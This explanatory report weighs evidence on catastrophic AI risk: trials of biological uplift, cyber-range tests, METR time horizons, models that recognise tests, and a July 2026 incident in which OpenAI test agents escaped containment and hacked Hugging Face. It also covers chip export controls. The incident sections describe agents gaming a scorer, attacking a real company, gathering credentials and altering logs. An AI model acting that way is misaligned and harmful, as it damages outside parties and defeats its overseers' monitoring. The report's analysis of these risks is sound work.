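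The organisers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Everyone had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
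|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among the 128 people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them.

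The other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned in advance.

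The uplift was much smaller than the fourfold gain at a computer, partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices could not spot the errors. Some techniques are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

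*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory about AI and biosecurity with data. But neither study tested trained biologists, who may matter most. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI has helped researchers more than it helped the novices in their study because a trained biologist is better placed to notice a model's mistakes and ask the right follow-up question. The results therefore may not apply to a terrorist group with even one competent biologist.

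The trial is also old by AI standards. It ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that current models could do. Earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic in 2025, had ten or fewer participants or were brief, so they add little evidence about this.

### From a laboratory task to an epidemic

Even a large effect in the Active Site trial would have been weak evidence about the risk of an epidemic. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. An attacker would have to complete the whole project without attracting attention, produce something that spreads between people, and release it. Health authorities would then try to contain the outbreak.

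Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the total also doubles, but only to about 0.06%. If AI doubles the chance at every stage, the total rises 32-fold, to about 1%. A trial that covers only some of the stages can't distinguish between these cases, so it can either understate or overstate the danger.

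In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risks, reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. That would follow if, for example, a quarter of the risk came from people whom AI could help and the rest came from other sources, such as accidents in existing laboratories (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The estimate is the forecasters' judgement, and it applies to outbreaks of any size, from a few cases to a pandemic.

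The forecasters had also overestimated the trial's results, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Once they saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. In the earlier tournament, four months of argument about extinction had barely changed anyone's mind. This is some sign that experiments can settle disputes that debate cannot, although seeing other people's answers can produce agreement on its own.

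### Attacks on computer networks

Hacking tests are more realistic than biology tests in one respect, because a model can carry out the entire attack itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked this ability since 2023. It uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden item, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where the model must link many steps.

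UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, but it does not report testing human hackers for comparison.

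Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 30%, an attacker with ten tries would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but only if failed attempts had no consequences. Setting off an alarm carried no penalty in the test, but in a real company it might bring in the security team.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers had told the model to attack and given it access. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range that simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack the machinery.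 Its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computation, which suggests that an attacker who could pay for more computation could get better results.

The institute has since added ranges with basic defences such as real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* (2026). On one of them, Anthropic's later Mythos 5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 3 of 10. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version, but neither model completed the hardest range.

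The difference between two successes and three could easily be chance. It matters more that anyone can download and modify Kimi's weights, and that the model refused none of the institute's tasks. Hacking ability that only the leading companies had in June 2026 was available to everyone by the end of the year.

Test scores can also be misleading because models sometimes cheat in capability tests. UK AISI looks for cheating and treats the number of cases it detects as a minimum.

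### How long AI systems can work alone

An AI system that escaped human control would have to manage complicated projects without help. METR measures progress toward this ability with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish such a task much faster.

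Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* is set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 90% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 108-hour task.

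The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that it was up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In its original data for 2019 to 2025, METR had found a doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

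The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the specific number literally.

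The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

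A larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Developers can train a model intensively on problems a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to appear. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

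In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar criticism using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. He calculates that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon could do any 27-hour job.

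How much this gap matters for loss of control depends on what a system would have to do. Breaking into a computer and copying files are tasks with clear outcomes, and models are improving fastest at tasks of that kind. Hiding from investigators for months or winning over human allies requires judgement in situations that nobody has set up in advance, and METR's main figures are much weaker evidence of how well models can do that.

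The horizon is also relevant to the rapid self-improvement that Scher and colleagues predict. Newsroom America mentions a separate, heavily redacted METR study, which suggests that AI may already have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A doubling is well short of the runaway growth that Scher and colleagues fear, but it is the kind of effect one would expect to see first.

### Unsafe behaviour and awareness of tests

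A dangerous ability leads to loss of control only if a system uses it without being asked. Testers therefore also give a model an ordinary task, along with an opportunity to do something it should not, and observe what it does.

UK AISI tested several models and found no case in which one sabotaged safety research unprompted. When sabotage was already under way, most of the models continued it in a small share of cases. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never.

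These results would be more reassuring if the models could not recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's trials, a pre-release version of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 to try to measure whether the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. In 43% of the test transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

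An outside researcher, peralice (2026), found a large effect in one case, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The researcher gave Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The researcher calls these findings very tentative, as they come from one task and a couple of days' work.

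To see why awareness weakens a good result, suppose that people think there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one fails half of the tests that it does not recognise. After one pass:

chance that the model is unsafe = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. It fails only 2% of the time, and a pass is worth almost nothing:

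chance that the model is unsafe = (0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8) ≈ 19.7%

That is close to the worst case, since it assumes the model changes its behaviour whenever it suspects a test. Testers can also run many scenarios, and a hundred independent tests would catch this model about 87% of the time. But the tests may not be independent. If the model fails to recognise a test only in dull situations, where it has no reason to misbehave, running more tests will not help much.

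Testers already have to allow for models suspecting that they are being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of a study at UK AISI because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also thought a newer Anthropic model might have behaved better partly because it suspected it was in a test.

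Bad results can also be misleading, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do something it would refuse to do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because some models also say they are in a simulation when they are in real use. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while believing it can't cause any.

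Cohen's warning to MPs about the limits of testing assumed that a system could tell when it was being tested. Some models have now shown this ability, although none of these findings shows that a current model is hiding a long-term plan.

Instead of relying only on tests before release, developers can have a second AI system monitor the first while it works, reading its actions and written reasoning, and stop it before it does harm. This safeguard is also getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties it depends on are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

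### Comparison with a nuclear test

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, produced the harmful effect itself, an explosion that physicists could measure. They could expect a bomb of the same design to release about as much energy over a city. Being watched could not change how the bomb performed. But the test did not show how many people a nuclear war would kill.

Nobody can run an equivalent test for AI, since it would mean starting an epidemic or letting a system try to seize power. Testers can establish that a model had an ability under stated conditions, and a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If Mythos Preview takes over a simulated network three times, it has the ability to do so. But if AI gives 77 novices little help in a laboratory, that may be because of their inexperience or because the models were from 2025.

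AI tests have more in common with the earlier laboratory measurements that led the United States and Britain to start controlling uranium. But physicists also had a theory that let them predict an explosion from those measurements. No accepted theory converts a 27-hour time horizon, or a 73% success rate on hacking challenges, into an expected number of deaths.

Governments do not always wait for such a number. The IAEA bases its significant quantities on the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, without estimating whether anyone will make one or how many people would die. A limit based on what an AI model can do would follow the same logic, but unlike the weight of plutonium, a model's abilities can become harder to measure as the model becomes more dangerous.

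## Real incidents and what they show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company's network. UK AISI had measured this ability only on simulated networks. The servers in this incident were real, and some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company, so it is harder to dismiss than bad behaviour in a simulation.

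### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' capabilities with ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which agents hack software to reach a hidden item. It used weaker safeguards than in its public products, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed.

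The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a message where others could find it, and this grew into a message board. OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

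In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden items themselves, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the program would also check how they got the items. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

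On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. Over the next two days the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator access to several groups of machines and collected passwords for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging system. They took a limited amount of private data, and some agents copied private test material to a public page. They also used four accounts on four other online services. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

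The lasting damage seems to have been small. The two companies found no evidence that the agents had compromised public models, datasets or the software that other firms download from Hugging Face, as Rigsby reports in *How an Autonomous AI Escaped Its OpenAI Security Test*.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that its defenders had to use a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on a US model blocked their requests. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, eight days after the agents had started running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI made the connection the next day and told the public on 21 July. It then locked away the research model and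 paused its largest planned training run.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the internal software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring such tests, and that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

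### A warning shot or a badly secured test

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called the attack "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and said heeding it would probably take global collaboration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot" but drew the milder lesson that safeguards must stay ahead of what models can do, if necessary by slowing development.

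Many security experts blamed the company more than the technology. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said the real story was OpenAI's failure to contain its own test. He added that AI systems had gamed their goals for years. Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University as saying that "the front door was left open" on some of the other accounts the agents used.

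In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems like those in nuclear power plants, says such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI had not done this.

The critics are right about the test environment. OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But weak containment is a better explanation for how the agents got out than for why they then attacked a company. Weakly secured networks are also common, so an agent that can break into only those still has many targets.

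The claim that the attack was within known abilities is also mostly right, but UK AISI could not say whether the models it tested would succeed against a company with active defenders. Hugging Face had defenders, and the agents still got in, partly through previously unknown flaws, before the defenders caught them.

Some agents in the HuggingFace attack wrote that it was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Others refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, was therefore too generous when he told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked and cheated, rather than gone rogue. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, is more accurate in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He found the attack worrying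 but noted that the system had set itself no high-level goal and was only trying to cheat on a test.

The attack is evidence about the theory of how AI could escape control. Like the dog that pushed children into the Seine, the agents pursued a score in a way nobody wanted. Gallow had doubted that agents would generally tend to gather resources, but some of these agents dropped their own tasks to collect access, passwords and information that might help the group. They had an unusual reason to do so, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved.

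The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated. The agents thought the scorer would read the records, and they were trying to fool it rather than the engineers. But the same skill would help them hide their actions from people.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had a plan to survive. The attack on Hugging Face died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI later switched off the model, which worked, although the company took a week to realise that it needed to.

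Denying chips to rivals or terrorists would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was entitled to its chips. A licence that required proof of containment and live monitoring of every test might have prevented it. The incident is therefore better evidence for licensing AI developers like reactor operators than for controlling chips like uranium. It justifies limits on chips only if one also accepts Soares's view that no developer will be able to contain much more capable models.

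### Other agents that reached real systems

AI companies had seen smaller escapes before July. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained access it was not meant to have. A researcher eating lunch in a park found out when the model sent an email, Booth writes. But *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model had been following an instruction to try to escape, so the case is evidence of ability rather than disobedience.

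The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal model that had escaped its test environment. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out before, and that the company always tried to fix the holes but could not fix every one. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined 44 documented cases of misaligned behaviour.

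OpenAI then searched its records for more cases. In September it disclosed six further incidents, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), and said it had notified dozens of outside organisations. Some of its agents had got past access controls or used exposed passwords. Others had posted what the company calls "agent spam" on other people's websites, and someone then had to clean it up. OpenAI also had to remove users' images that had ended up on hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

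In most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed, its agents had only read public pages to answer research questions, including pages belonging to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found a more serious case in which agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on a Department of Education website and failed, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports.

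These cases make it hard to treat the July attack as a freak event at one company, but they do not show that attacks of that size are common. OpenAI still calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case it has found.

### People who use AI to attack

AI has also helped people who meant to do harm. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Victims included health care providers and emergency services.

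Three months later Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The AI also made things up, such as by reporting passwords that did not work.

In February 2026, Amazon described a less skilled attacker, a person or small group who used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 network firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in largely through weak passwords and moved on when a target was better defended.

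AI now helps hackers in real attacks as well as in laboratory tests, and a few people using it can do work that used to take a team. The damage so far has been theft, spying and extortion. None of it comes near the harm a nuclear weapon would cause, though an attack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill people.

AI also finds software flaws in large numbers. The technology site Clubic reported that over 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

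That steady share is some comfort. If AI had let attackers turn newly found flaws into working attacks much more often than before, the share should have risen. But the total matters too:

2025: fewer than 50,000 flaws × 1.4% = fewer than 700 exploited

2026: more than 100,000 flaws × 1.4% = more than 1,400 exploited

If the share was the same in both years, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws in the second year. The share should have fallen if the extra flaws were mostly obscure ones that only defenders would have found.

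The figure is a poor measure of harm because it counts flaws, and one flaw can affect a single office or millions of computers. It leaves out undetected attacks and break-ins that rely on weak or exposed passwords, like those Amazon described. Attackers may also later exploit flaws recorded only last month.

### Gaps in the record

The public knows about the July attack partly because Hugging Face noticed it. OpenAI had no legal duty to report the attack. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Booth, Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, and that the state weakened it after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

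The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of events, so they did not examine the earlier warning signs or the later break-in at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. IAEA inspectors depend on cooperation too, but they work under treaties rather than at the operator's invitation.

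In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised the suspicion that OpenAI's warnings about this attack double as advertising. That is a fair reason to be wary of the tone of OpenAI's statements, but a weak reason to doubt the attack, because the victim reported it first and outside researchers later confirmed it from the agents' messages.

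A rising count of incidents is not good evidence of rising danger, because the count depends so much on who looks for them. Many of the September cases came to light because OpenAI had started a review, and some were months old. Likewise, a company that reports no incidents may not have checked for any.

People also disagree on what to count. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates AI "incidents" from "hazards". An automated entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the July attack as an incident because it disrupted real infrastructure. OpenAI says that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident. Under state law, neither the attack nor anything smaller would count. Nuclear regulators share a seven-level scale, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below, so they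 can distinguish a leaking valve from an accident like Chernobyl. Nothing similar is in general use for AI, and a total that combines the Hugging Face attack with a visit to a census page means little.

### From small incidents to catastrophe

Safety engineers have long hoped to predict disasters from minor accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every serious injury in a factory there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. A similar ratio for AI could help us estimate how many escapes would end in catastrophe, but only if small and large accidents had the same causes. At BP's refinery in Texas City, the injury rate was falling before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The rate was a poor warning of the explosion because slips and falls have little to do with the pressure in a tower.

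Some causes of the July attack, such as agents ignoring the limits of their task and developers rushing, could contribute to a much larger disaster. But to take power permanently, AI systems would also need a goal that outlasts one test, a way to keep running after their developer noticed what they were doing, and the means to overcome governments and armies. The attack provides no evidence that current models have any of these.

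How far the attack should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected before it. Suppose someone put the chance of a permanent loss of control at 10%. They thought an incident like this was 90% likely by now if that danger was real, and 60% likely if it was not:

new estimate = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If they had thought such an incident only 10% likely in a safe world, the same event would raise their estimate to 50%. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like this (Toner, 2026). Sceptics such as Gkoutzis were not surprised either. People on both sides who expected it have little reason to change their views, but those who thought AI agents would stay within their instructions should revise theirs a good deal.

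The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of one were 20% a year, there would be an 80% chance of getting through any one year safely. The years before 2026 hardly count, because models then could not have carried out the July attack. The record also could not include human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

Nuclear near-misses are easier to interpret. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that one simple switch had prevented a major catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

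In both cases people already knew what a hydrogen bomb does to a city, even if they disagreed about the effects of a full-scale war. They could therefore ask how many safeguards had failed and how many were left, which in North Carolina was one. After the July attack, investigators could list the safeguards that had failed, but nobody knows how many others would have to fail before the hacking of a company led to a permanent loss of control.

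## Whether chips and computing power can be controlled like uranium

Even a government convinced that AI is dangerous would need a scarce input to control, one it could keep others from getting. Researchers can check whether such an input exists by counting factories, chips and data centres, so the evidence here is firmer than the evidence on loss of control.

Uranium is practical to control because few suppliers can enrich it, inspectors have ways to detect it, and every nuclear weapon needs either uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come from even fewer suppliers. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

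### The suppliers

More than a dozen countries mine uranium, and Kazakhstan produces about two-fifths of the total. But only four companies do nearly all of the world's commercial enrichment: Russia's Rosatom, the European firms Urenco and Orano, and the China National Nuclear Corporation. A determined state can still build its own plant, as Pakistan did with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s.

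The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues. TSMC relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the main type of AI chip. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

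Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022. A government could therefore control them without restricting phones, cars or home computers.

These market shares are several years old, but China has not built a rival industry of similar size since. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Feith, who supports export controls, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce about 1 to 2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026.

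Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips to China would encourage it to build a supply chain without American involvement. That could still happen over ten or twenty years, which matters for plans like the one from Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that might last decades.

### Smuggled and rented chips

A government knows where to apply its rules because there are few chip suppliers, but buyers can resell the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so the Chinese market is the best available test of whether suppliers can keep chips from a determined buyer.

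Export controls have only partly kept AI chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative journalism to document the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) by the end of 2025. Including undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

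According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion suggests smuggling but does not prove it, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

Leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, by an Epoch AI estimate that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites. Smugglers would therefore have taken about 3% of the world's supply. If 3% of the world's highly enriched uranium went missing, it could be enough for more than a thousand bombs. The loss of 3% of AI chips is less alarming, because a few stolen chips do not make a frontier model. But a developer who gathered 33,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the median estimate, could carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four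 months:

33,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 30% of full speed ≈ 9.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (9.8 × 10^18) ≈ 10 million seconds, or 118 days

The chip speed and the 30% are the figures that Sastry and colleagues use for their own cost estimate.

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and that most of this comes from Chinese-made chips and data centres abroad. That is about 14% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The two estimates use different methods, but the gap between them shows how much an inspector could miss by looking only at who owns the chips.

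### The US rule of November 2026

Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but renting out access to the chips didn't require one. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Representative Michael Lawler complained that the existing controls covered physical exports and let China reach the same technology "through the cloud". US officials suspect one large provider, Megaspeed of Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China as well as renting out computing power.

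The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is not a complete ban, because officials will decide each application separately. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

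The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it classes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

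"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

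990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

At 30% of full speed, 760 H100s would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about 50 days for one of 10^24. If the operator obeys the limit, it therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting a frontier-sized cluster in one place.

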